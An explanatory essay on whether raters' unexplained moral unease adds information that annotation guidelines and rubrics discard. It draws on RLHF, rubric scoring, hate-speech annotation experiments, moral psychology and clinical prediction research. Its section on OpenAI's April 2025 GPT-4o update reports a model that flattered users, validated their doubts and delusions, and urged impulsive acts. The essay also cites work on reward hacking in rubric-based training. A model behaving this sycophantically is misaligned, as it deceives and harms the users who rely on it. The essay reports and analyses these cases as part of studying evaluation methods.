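# Do human raters' moral intuitions carry information that annotation guidelines remove?

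## What raters and their guidelines do, and what counts as a lost signal

Raters judge material for a company or a research team, such as answers from a chatbot, pictures from an image generator, or posts on a social network. Most of them follow guidelines, which are written instructions on what to look for and how to decide. Guidelines make ratings consistent, so that a post gets the same label whoever rates it. But they leave little room for a rater who finds nothing in the instructions against an answer and still thinks something is wrong with it. Such reactions may contain information about real problems. They may also reflect only the rater's mood, tastes or prejudices, in which case it is better for guidelines to exclude them.

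### What ratings are for

Chatbot developers use ratings both to train a model and to test it. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to give higher scores to answers that raters would pick. The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. No one has to explain why one answer was better. If raters tend to reject answers that strike them as manipulative, the preference model can learn whatever feature those answers share, even if no rater could have named it.

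Developers test a finished model by grading its work on a fixed set of tasks. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, runs one such test, the AI Productivity Index, which covers tasks from medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's contractors help create both the tasks and the rubric. A rubric is a list of written criteria, each scored separately, with the scores then added up. The alternative is a holistic rating, a single overall judgment. Raters in RLHF usually make this kind of judgment when they choose between two answers.

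Social networks need ratings to decide which posts to remove. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years combined automatic detection with paid human moderators from firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the requests that people used to review. Meta planned to cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90%, though appeals still usually went to a person. These figures come from a Financial Times report that the Chinese outlet ifeng Tech relayed in *Meta Reported to Replace Human Moderators with AI* (2026).

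*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of Meta's own staff think the change has gone badly. They told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts can be true, since an average can improve while the hard cases get worse. If Meta counts mistakes against its own policies, as the wording suggests, its figure also leaves out harmful posts that break no policy, whether a person or a machine reviewed them.

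### From loose instructions to checklists

Early chatbot training gave raters a good deal of freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure used by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Raters chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate sessions, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers gave a few instructions, such as a reminder that lying isn't helpful, but largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did this deliberately, arguing that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

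The results offer some support both for and against trusting raters' intuitions. The preference models that Anthropic trained on these choices did far better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the raters agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and the paper describes this agreement as poor. Raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic had picked its regular raters for the quality of their writing, without checking how well they agreed with anyone. Even this loose procedure filtered out some reactions. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest setting, which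 is where a faint, unexplained dislike might well end up.

Later the same year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but, for harmlessness, used feedback from an AI model working from a short list of written principles. Anthropic therefore first automated the part of the job that relied most on raters' moral sense.

Since then, written criteria have spread through the field. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the period up to 2023 as one in which developers treated quality as indivisible. A single score gave them little idea why a model had failed. Rubrics split the judgment into parts. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and tone, while an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The survey also cites evidence that itemised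 criteria make better training rewards than a single score. Experts wrote some of the largest rubrics by hand. For HealthBench, a medical test for chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or just under ten each. That is expensive, and developers now often have language models draft the criteria, sometimes a new set for every request.

People still do much of the annotation work. *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers who produce training data. Some write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some use rubrics to grade chatbot answers. One woman judged conversations between chatbots and users on criteria such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. A job advertisement sought experts in what young North American teenagers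 find funny and required them to "explain humor using clear, logical language", which would exclude someone who always knows which joke will work but can't say why.

When a rubric serves as a training reward, an AI judge, meaning a language model that does the rating in place of a person, usually applies it. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, sets out a simple version of the arithmetic. Take an answer and a rubric with $m$ criteria. For criterion number $i$ the judge returns a value $v_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward $s$ is the share of criteria that the answer passes:

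$$s = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_m}{m}$$

An answer that meets eight criteria out of ten earns 0.8. A flaw that no criterion mentions doesn't change the score, so the reward doesn't directly train the model to avoid it. This is the clearest difference from RLHF with human choices, where such a flaw can still lower an answer's score if enough raters dislike the answer.

But written criteria do not remove the judge's own contribution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that rubrics are ordinary texts, and that their ambiguities affect the training that relies on them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with five different AI judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking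 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a judge's biases enter the reward directly. A company that replaces human raters with a rubric and an AI judge has therefore replaced the raters' unwritten leanings with the judge's.

### Moral intuition and unexplained unease

A moral intuition is a judgment, made without conscious reasoning, that something is right or wrong. For example, someone who hears that a nurse mocked a dying patient condemns it at once. People can often find reasons for the judgment easily afterwards, and when they do, a guideline writer can turn the intuition into a rule.

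Unease is harder to use when the rater can't explain it. Suppose a teenage girl asks a chatbot how to lose weight. The reply is accurate and kind, suggests seeing a doctor, and passes every item on the rubric, but the rater still dislikes it. The reply may praise the girl's self-control in a way that could feed an eating disorder, and the rater might realize this after another hour of thought. Or the rater may have slept badly, or may dislike cheerful chatbots. These cases can feel exactly the same to the rater.

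A rating procedure can lose a rater's moral reaction in more than one place. The form may have no field for it, or the instructions may require raters to set their feelings aside. If the reaction influences a rater's label anyway, a majority vote among several raters may cancel it out. These losses are faults only if the reaction was worth keeping, and agreement between raters, the measure researchers most often report, does not show whether it was.

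### An experiment with hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much guidelines change ratings. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language, and annotation is the labelling of data.) They distinguish two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the labels work like a very detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view, which the guidelines spell out. This suits a company that wants to enforce a policy. Facebook's moderators once relied largely on gut feeling, but its guidelines ran to 300 pages by the time a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

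Röttger and colleagues hold that neither approach is better in general, and that problems arise when the people who build a dataset don't choose between them. Surveying beliefs faithfully may take dozens or hundreds of raters for a single post, and taking a majority vote at the end risks discarding minority beliefs. Guidelines can never cover every case, and whoever writes them decides which belief counts, although that decision is at least written down, so others can dispute it.

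They recruited 60 people in Britain, split them at random into three groups of 20, and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines and with instructions to try to disregard any personal feelings about whether it was hateful. The control group answered the same question about criteria but had only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or members of that group for belonging to it.

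The researchers reported agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for groups of raters. It corrects for the fact that people who label at random will often agree by luck. The calculation begins with a single post. Twenty raters form 190 pairs, and one counts the share of pairs in which both people chose the same label. The average of that share over all posts is the observed agreement, $P_o$. The expected agreement, $P_e$, is how often two labels would match if one drew them at random from the whole pool. Kappa is the part of the distance between luck and perfection that the raters actually covered:

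$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose 80% of the labels in a dataset are "not hateful". Two random labels then match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). If raters agree on 84% of pairs, kappa is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. If they agree on 74%, kappa is only about 0.19.

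| Group | What the raters had to go on | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a very large difference, while a short definition made none. The control group also disagreed over much the same posts as the descriptive group, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. Many older datasets came with only a paragraph of explanation, so their labels probably contain a good deal of personal judgment, whatever the instructions said.

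Two features of the design limit what the results show. The researchers wanted disagreement, so they picked only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. A kappa of 0.20 therefore exaggerates how much people would differ over an ordinary stream of posts. The prompts also differed in more than the length of the guidelines, because only the prescriptive group read the sentence about disregarding feelings. Some of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78 may come from that sentence, but the experiment cannot show how much.

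### Why agreement is not validity

A label is valid if it is right about the thing it claims to measure, such as whether a post is hateful or an answer would hurt someone. Agreement, which kappa measures, is a different property. If guidelines defined a hateful post as any post with an exclamation mark, kappa would be close to 1, but the labels would be useless for identifying hate. The guidelines in the experiment were surely far better than that, but kappa can't be used to check. Röttger and colleagues claim only that detailed guidelines can get people to apply a specified belief, and their experiment included no outside measure of harm against which to check that belief.

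The low figure for the descriptive group is just as hard to interpret. Agreement statistics come from a tradition which assumes that every item has one true label, so that any disagreement is noise, as Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*. That assumption fails when raters give their own opinions. Kappa can be equally low whether two raters differ because one clicked carelessly or because they hold opposite and perfectly stable views. Telling these cases apart would require showing the same posts to the same raters again, which this experiment did not do. The descriptive group's labels also cannot be treated as a sample of unexplained unease, because a rater who personally felt that a post was hateful may have had excellent reasons that nobody asked about.

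Consistency still matters, because labels that would change every time a rater repeated the task cannot predict anything. Röttger and colleagues regard agreement as a useful though noisy sign of quality in prescriptive work. The missing evidence is a record, from the same rater, of both the label given under the guidelines and the reaction the rater had to set aside to follow them.

### When a reaction counts as a signal

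With such a record, one could ask whether a reaction is repeatable, whether it predicts harm, and whether it adds anything to the written criteria. People often conflate these questions, but they can have different answers. Earlier research that Röttger and colleagues cite found that raters who are not Black are more likely to label African American English as toxic. A rater could have that reaction consistently even if it had nothing to do with harm. Disgust at a racial slur may predict harm very well, but any decent set of guidelines already mentions slurs, so the disgust adds no information.

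Signal here means information in a rater's reaction that improves the prediction of a real problem when added to the guideline-based rating. Psychologists who evaluate tests call this incremental validity. Noise is variation that would not recur if the same rater judged the same item again. A prejudice that recurs is neither signal nor noise, and averaging repeated judgments will not remove it.

To illustrate the test, suppose 1,000 chatbot answers pass a rubric, but 20 of them are harmful. Raters also say whether each answer makes them uneasy, for any reason or none. They feel uneasy about 12 of the 20 harmful answers and 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

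| | Uneasy | Not uneasy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 answers that passed the rubric, 20 (2%) are harmful. Raters feel uneasy about 110 of the answers, and 12 of those (about 11%) are harmful. Of the other 890, 8 (just under 1%) are harmful. The rubric gave all 1,000 answers the same verdict, so only the raters' unease distinguishes the two groups. That unease is signal by the definition above, and a procedure that never records it loses that signal.

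Most of the flags are also false alarms (98 of 110, or 89%). Raters react to 60% of the harmful answers and only 10% of the harmless ones, but harmless answers outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. If harm were ten times rarer, with 2 harmful answers in 1,000, and raters reacted at the same rates, only about 1 in 84 flags would be correct.

The value of the flags depends on how the company uses them. Deleting every flagged answer would remove 98 good answers to stop 12 harmful ones. If a second reviewer checked the flagged answers instead, about one in nine would be harmful, compared with one in 50 answers chosen at random. Either way, 8 harmful answers pass the rubric without being flagged by the raters.

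The arithmetic requires knowing which 20 answers are harmful, and in practice this is the difficult part. That knowledge must come from outside the ratings, for instance from injuries to users or an expert investigation. If a company defines harm as a breach of its rubric, raters' unease can never add information, because every answer in the table passed the rubric. If it defines harm as whatever makes raters uneasy, their unease is correct by definition.

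People who disagree about raters' intuitions disagree partly about what a real table of this kind would look like and partly about what to do with the flags. Some believe that guidelines discard real warnings, because raters can notice a danger before anyone can put it into words. Others believe that guidelines remove mostly noise and prejudice, and that the few true warnings don't justify the errors and unfairness that come with them. Still others would let raters raise a concern on intuition alone, then use written criteria to settle it.

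## The view that guidelines discard real warnings

The argument that guidelines discard real warnings has four steps:

1. People can detect patterns that they cannot put into words.
2. Some moral problems first reach people in this form, as a sense that something is wrong, before anyone can say what.
3. Guidelines list only the problems that their authors foresaw and could describe.
4. So raters who keep strictly to guidelines will pass some material even though they noticed a real problem with it.

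Someone could accept this conclusion and still prefer guidelines, because it doesn't establish how many warnings are lost or how many false alarms a company would have to accept to keep them. To recommend changing how companies collect ratings, a defender of the view also has to show that such reactions are right often enough to be worth the trouble.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea that people know things they cannot state comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", is from a book he wrote after *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and is quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*. *Tacit Knowing* begins with skills. Someone can ride a bicycle without knowing how she keeps her balance, or while being completely wrong about it. Polanyi then turns to recognition. People know a friend's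 face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among several. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but have to learn at the bedside what a disease looks like.

Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to a whole by relying on details they are not attending to. A doctor who recognizes an illness uses many small features of the patient, but her attention is on the illness. Polanyi calls her knowledge of those features tacit.

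He also had experimental evidence. In one study he describes, psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they got them wrong. If raters are at all like this, their reactions can be accurate even when their explanations are mistaken, and a company that dismisses an objection because the rater's reason doesn't hold up may be dismissing a good one.

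The subjects in that study could learn from the shock because it followed within moments, but a rater who approves a harmful answer almost never hears about the harm. Polanyi also notes that once someone had identified the syllables, people could observe them directly, so tacit knowledge may be tacit only for a while. This doesn't undermine the argument, which requires only that the feeling come before the rule.

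### Feelings that come before reasons

Polanyi's examples concern matters of fact, such as a face, a disease or a coming shock. A defender also needs some reason to think that people notice moral problems in the same way. Haidt (2001) offers one in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. His social intuitionist model holds that the intuition usually comes first and the reasoning afterwards, whereas most psychologists of morality at the time held that people reach a moral judgment by reasoning about harm, rights and fairness.

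The model has four main links. First, an event triggers an intuition, which produces a judgment. Second, the person searches for arguments to support that judgment. Third, she offers these arguments to other people, and they change a listener's mind only by triggering a new intuition. Fourth, her friends' condemnation of something pushes her towards condemning it too, even without an argument. Haidt also allows for two rarer routes, in which a person reasons her way past a weak intuition, or puts herself in someone else's place and feels a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

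Some of Haidt's evidence came from interviews about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most of the American and Brazilian participants said nobody was hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong anyway. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdict better than anything they said about its consequences. In related interviews, some people ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

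If Haidt is right, raters who have to justify each label will mostly give arguments they thought of after judging, and these may not reveal what they reacted to. He also cites findings that looking for reasons can temporarily change a person's attitude, so requiring reasons might alter a rater's reaction before anyone records it.

None of this shows that the intuitions are correct. Haidt stresses that he is describing how people judge, not how they ought to, and he cites work showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often produce poor or even disastrous results in public policy. His own interviews also make it harder to treat feelings as warnings. The researchers wrote the stories to contain no plausible harm, and people condemned the acts anyway, so a rater who reacted the same way would be raising a false alarm.

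Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, is more hopeful about intuition. He draws on neuroscience to argue that the brain's affective system, which produces feelings, is a flexible learning system, whereas many psychologists had described moral feelings as quick, automatic, push-button responses. The system builds and keeps revising an evaluation of a person's surroundings, and its feelings can guide her well because they draw on long experience. Railton calls this fit between feeling and circumstance "attunement".

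Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, retells Railton's main example, a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she has a growing sense, which she can't explain at first, that she isn't reaching the jury. She eventually gives up her usual detached style, which the jurors had found cold and condescending, speaks to them from conviction, and wins. She treats the feeling as information and thinks about it, which is roughly what a defender of this view would want an uneasy rater to do.

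Railton also discusses a story that Haidt made famous, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why. Railton replies that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, which was reckless even though it turned out well. People who condemn them may have sensed a risk that they couldn't name.

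A chatbot's answer could also be a bad risk that happens to do the user no harm, and a rater's objection to it would then count as a false alarm. Nobody could tell from one pair of siblings whether the act was a bad risk or a safe one. But a chatbot may give much the same answer to thousands of people, and a bad risk should then show up in the number who come to harm.

Greene accepts that learned intuitions can be intelligent, but says the learning requires good data (a representative range of cases) and good training (feedback in line with the values one actually holds). Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. He thinks moral intuitions are reasonably reliable for everyday cooperation within a group but unreliable when groups with different values disagree, since each group's training may simply reinforce its own side.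 By that standard, a rater's sense that a chatbot is flattering someone probably deserves more trust than her sense that a political post is hateful, because most adults have met flatterers and seen the results.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a later reply to Railton in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, argues that philosophers who appeal to moral intuitions still have to give reasons for trusting them, even if those intuitions come from a sophisticated learning system.

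### What guidelines can foresee

The claim that guidelines contain only what their authors foresaw holds for narrow, specific rules, but guidelines can also use broad words. An instruction to mark down "manipulative" answers doesn't list every form of manipulation. The rater has to recognize it, and she may use the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi described. He argued that a definition always leaves a gap that the person using it has to bridge.

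Raters therefore still use intuition when they follow guidelines, wherever the wording is loose. This makes their labels less consistent, as happened with the short definition in the hate speech experiment. So the argument applies mainly to detailed guidelines and yes-or-no rubrics, which leave the least room for intuition.

A company can also add a rule to its guidelines once it learns of a new kind of problem, and raters who follow the guidelines will then catch it. The damage done in the meantime depends on how soon the company learns of the problem, and raters' unease could help it learn sooner.

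### Repugnance as evidence

Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, made a much bolder case for trusting reactions that nobody can fully explain. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) argued for a ban on cloning people, soon after scientists in Britain had cloned Dolly the sheep. Kass admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. In crucial cases, however, he thinks repugnance expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He doubts that anyone can fully justify our horror at father-daughter incest, eating human flesh, or murder, yet nobody thinks the horror suspect for that reason.

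From this he concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it. The burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the revulsion as timidity or superstition. If a company applied his rule to ratings, it would have to show that an answer was harmless whenever the answer repelled enough raters. Kass also gives reasons against cloning, including that it would confuse a child's identity and turn procreation into a kind of manufacture. But he thinks these reasons only partly explain what people already grasp through revulsion.

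In *Hiding from humanity*, a book on disgust and shame in the law, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) answers Kass in detail. She points out that nearly all of his examples have obvious victims. A rule against harming people without their consent already forbids rape and murder, and a father's incest with his daughter harms the daughter. She finds only one example, the mutilation of a corpse, that might fall outside such a rule, and there she would rather reflect and argue than assume that the disgust is wise. By the test for a signal, the repugnance in most of Kass's examples adds nothing, because a written rule already gives the same verdict.

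Her main objection is that many people have felt disgust at Jews and at mixed-race couples, and many still feel it when they see people with mental disabilities in public. If Kass says disgust was a good guide in all these cases, his position is monstrous. If he says it was a bad guide in some, he needs a criterion for telling good disgust from bad, and he doesn't offer one. People can also feel no disgust at things that are wrong. Racism and sexism have done great damage in societies where most people found them normal, and sharp business practice can even win admiration.

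Drawing on the psychologist Paul Rozin, Nussbaum explains these errors by describing disgust as a fear of contamination, which people project onto groups they regard as low or animal. In one of Rozin's experiments, people sniffed the same smell of decay from two vials after hearing that one held cheese and the other held faeces. Those who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it, and those who thought it was faeces found it repellent. Their beliefs about the substance largely determined their reactions. Similarly, a rater who dislikes the idea of a machine offering comfort might dislike a chatbot's consoling answer, whatever it said.

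She does not reject emotion in general. She argues that anger contains the thought that someone has done a wrongful harm, and that an angry person can put that thought to others and persuade them. She thinks a disgusted person has nothing comparable to share. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview for the magazine Reason, Sanchez asked her whether widespread disgust might serve an evolved social function that nobody can specify. She accepted a simple form of the idea, agreeing that it is sensible not to drink milk that smells disgusting, since people can't keep testing their food for bacteria. She would not extend this to disgust at groups of people.

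Nussbaum's reply therefore counts more strongly against some reactions than others. A rater who feels that a chatbot is manipulating a lonely user may be closer to fear or anger than to disgust. Unease about a user's dialect, sexuality or disability looks much more like the cases on her list. But both may seem to the rater like the same vague sense that something is wrong, so her demand for a criterion applies here too. Kass had no criterion to offer, but a company could at least record which reactions turned out to be right.

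### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to describe a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially by being too flattering or agreeable.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new version had to go through. Tests on fixed sets of questions measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and also covered answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,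 their preferences between answers and how they used the product. Experienced staff also spent a good deal of time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, but they also rely on judgment and taste.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

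The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. However, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because of these subjective reports alone, and it chose to launch.

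The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as possible grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give the testers' sessions more weight in final decisions, improve its fixed tests and A/B experiments, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It began adding tests for sycophancy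 to its launch process so that detecting it would not depend on testers' impressions.

Much of this is what we would expect if the argument were right. Experienced people sensed a fault that the measurements missed, and the company had no procedure that gave their reaction enough weight. But OpenAI had foreseen the problem. Its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the failure was in the tests, which didn't check for it. The case therefore supports a weaker claim than that nobody could have written the rule in advance.

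The evidence on the other side also consisted largely of unexplained reactions, since a user who clicks thumbs-up gives no reason and follows no guidelines. OpenAI weighed the feelings of a few experts against those of many users and went with the users. Using the users' feelings as a training reward had probably helped to make the model sycophantic. So the case gives some support to the intuitions of people who know a model well, but none to the idea that people's spontaneous reactions are reliable in general.

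It is also unclear what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, gave a different account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes it. The new version, which staff called HH, did best in the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team in charge of the model's tone held its own vibe check, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved the release.

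If the Times is right, the testers could name the problem, and the case shows that managers should listen to clear objections from their experts. If OpenAI is right, the testers' unease was vague and the worry they stated was about style. The case is an example of unexplained unease only in OpenAI's version, and in that version the testers had not identified the danger.

Above all, this is a single case, and people discuss it because the hunch proved right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about every new version, their unease carried no information about this one.

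They may also have missed something earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. This was before the April update, and The Decoder reports that the rollback restored the March version.

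### What raters wrote about strange pictures

Unlike the expert testers at OpenAI, the raters in *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) were ordinary people, and there were many more of them. The researchers, who work at Google, took 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the picture an image generator had made from it, from a collection built to draw unsafe pictures out of such systems. They recruited 637 raters, chosen for a mix of gender, age and ethnicity, and each judged about 50 pairs. Raters scored on a five-point scale how harmful each picture was to themselves and how harmful it would be to others, and picked the type of harm from a list. They could also write comments, and left 5,372.

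Many of the comments concerned things the list didn't cover. "Fear" and its synonyms appeared 233 times, often in comments on violent pictures but also in comments on pictures that raters had marked as not harmful. Some raters judged the prompt as well as the picture, although the instructions were to concentrate on the picture. The raters who came closest to expressing unexplained unease could say only that an image was "weird", "just odd" or "just a strange pic", the phrase that gave the paper its title.

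The researchers then used a language model to detect moral language in the comments. Its six categories were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, from a theory that Haidt helped develop. Purity covers decency and contamination and is closely tied to disgust. The model found moral content in 24.4% of the comments, but in only 7.0% of the prompts and nowhere in the task instructions. Even when a prompt contained no moral language, about a quarter of the comments on it did, so raters evidently raised moral concerns without being asked to.

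It is harder to say how common this was. Raters commented on only 16.8% of the pairs they judged, so comments with moral content accompanied about 4% of all ratings. A third of the raters never commented, while 90 people, about 14% of the total, each left more than 20 comments and together wrote at least a third of all comments. The other raters may have had similar reactions without writing them down, or may have had none.

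Wang and colleagues found that raters gave higher harm ratings to comments containing moral language. The regression coefficient, which measures how much the harm rating rises when a comment contains a given kind of language, was 0.85 for purity, 0.79 for care and 0.76 for equality. If these figures are in points on the five-point scale, comments with purity language were rated almost a full point more harmful. Raters also agreed slightly less on comments with care or purity language.

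The same person wrote the comment and set the harm score, so the link with purity shows that people who describe a picture in terms of indecency also call it harmful, not that disgust detects harm. The words in prompts that best predicted comments about purity included "nudity", "naked" and "sexual", and the raters' list of harms already had an entry for sexual content. In those cases the moral language may only repeat what the rater had recorded by ticking a box. To show that it adds anything, the researchers would have needed a measure of harm from outside the ratings, such as complaints from people who later saw the pictures, but they collected none.

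Some of the raters' unease came from image generators' mistakes, such as distorted faces and misplaced limbs. Raters called these pictures scary, disturbing or uncanny. One rater took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another wrote of a different picture that it wasn't harmful at all and that the man just had a bit of a distorted face. A developer who treated every uneasy comment as a safety warning would spend part of the time investigating drawing errors. Wang and colleagues suggest asking raters separately how distorted a picture is and how much the distortion affects their sense of harm.

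## The view that guidelines remove mostly noise and prejudice

Defenders of guidelines can grant that raters sometimes notice a real problem before anyone can describe it. But they think raters have many more reactions that come from a bad mood, personal taste or dislike of some group, and that nobody can tell the two kinds apart at the time. Guidelines that exclude both kinds would then remove far more error than insight. Defenders can also cite seventy years of research on prediction, in which experienced people seldom did better than a simple rule.

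### Simple rules against experienced people

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a professional forms an overall judgment from the information, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the information. The outcomes predicted included whether a prisoner would reoffend and whether a student would do well. The formulas did as well as the professionals, or better, in nearly every study.

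The formula can be simple. In 1979, the American psychologist Robyn Dawes described a University of Oregon committee that had rated applicants for graduate study. Its ratings correlated only 0.19 with the ratings teaching staff later gave the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's college correlated 0.48 with those later ratings.

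In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from a personality test, so that each formula imitated one clinician. Most of the formulas then diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, presumably because a formula applies the same rule every time. This is a good argument for guidelines, because it suggests that a company could write down what its raters usually look for, apply that strictly, and get better labels than the raters produce on their own.

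Later reviews mostly agree with Meehl. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared ways of combining information about job applicants. Formulas predicted later job performance more than 50% better than holistic judgments did.

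The usual reply is that rules outperform judgment only where someone already knows the right variables. In all these comparisons, researchers had a list of relevant facts and could check the predictions against what happened later. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which has no variable for it. A rater who senses a new kind of manipulation in a chatbot's answer may be in the same position.

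Dawes, Meehl and David Faust answered in 1989 that people who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions like the professor's broken leg, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. A rater who feels uneasy but can't say why has an even weaker case for overruling the guidelines than the professor's friends, who can say that he broke his leg.

In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, scored particular features of each sample, and rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' feature scores did predict survival. The doctors had noticed things that mattered but combined them badly. Raters might likewise be good at noticing problems but poor at reaching a verdict. If so, a company should want their observations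 even if it ignores their conclusions.

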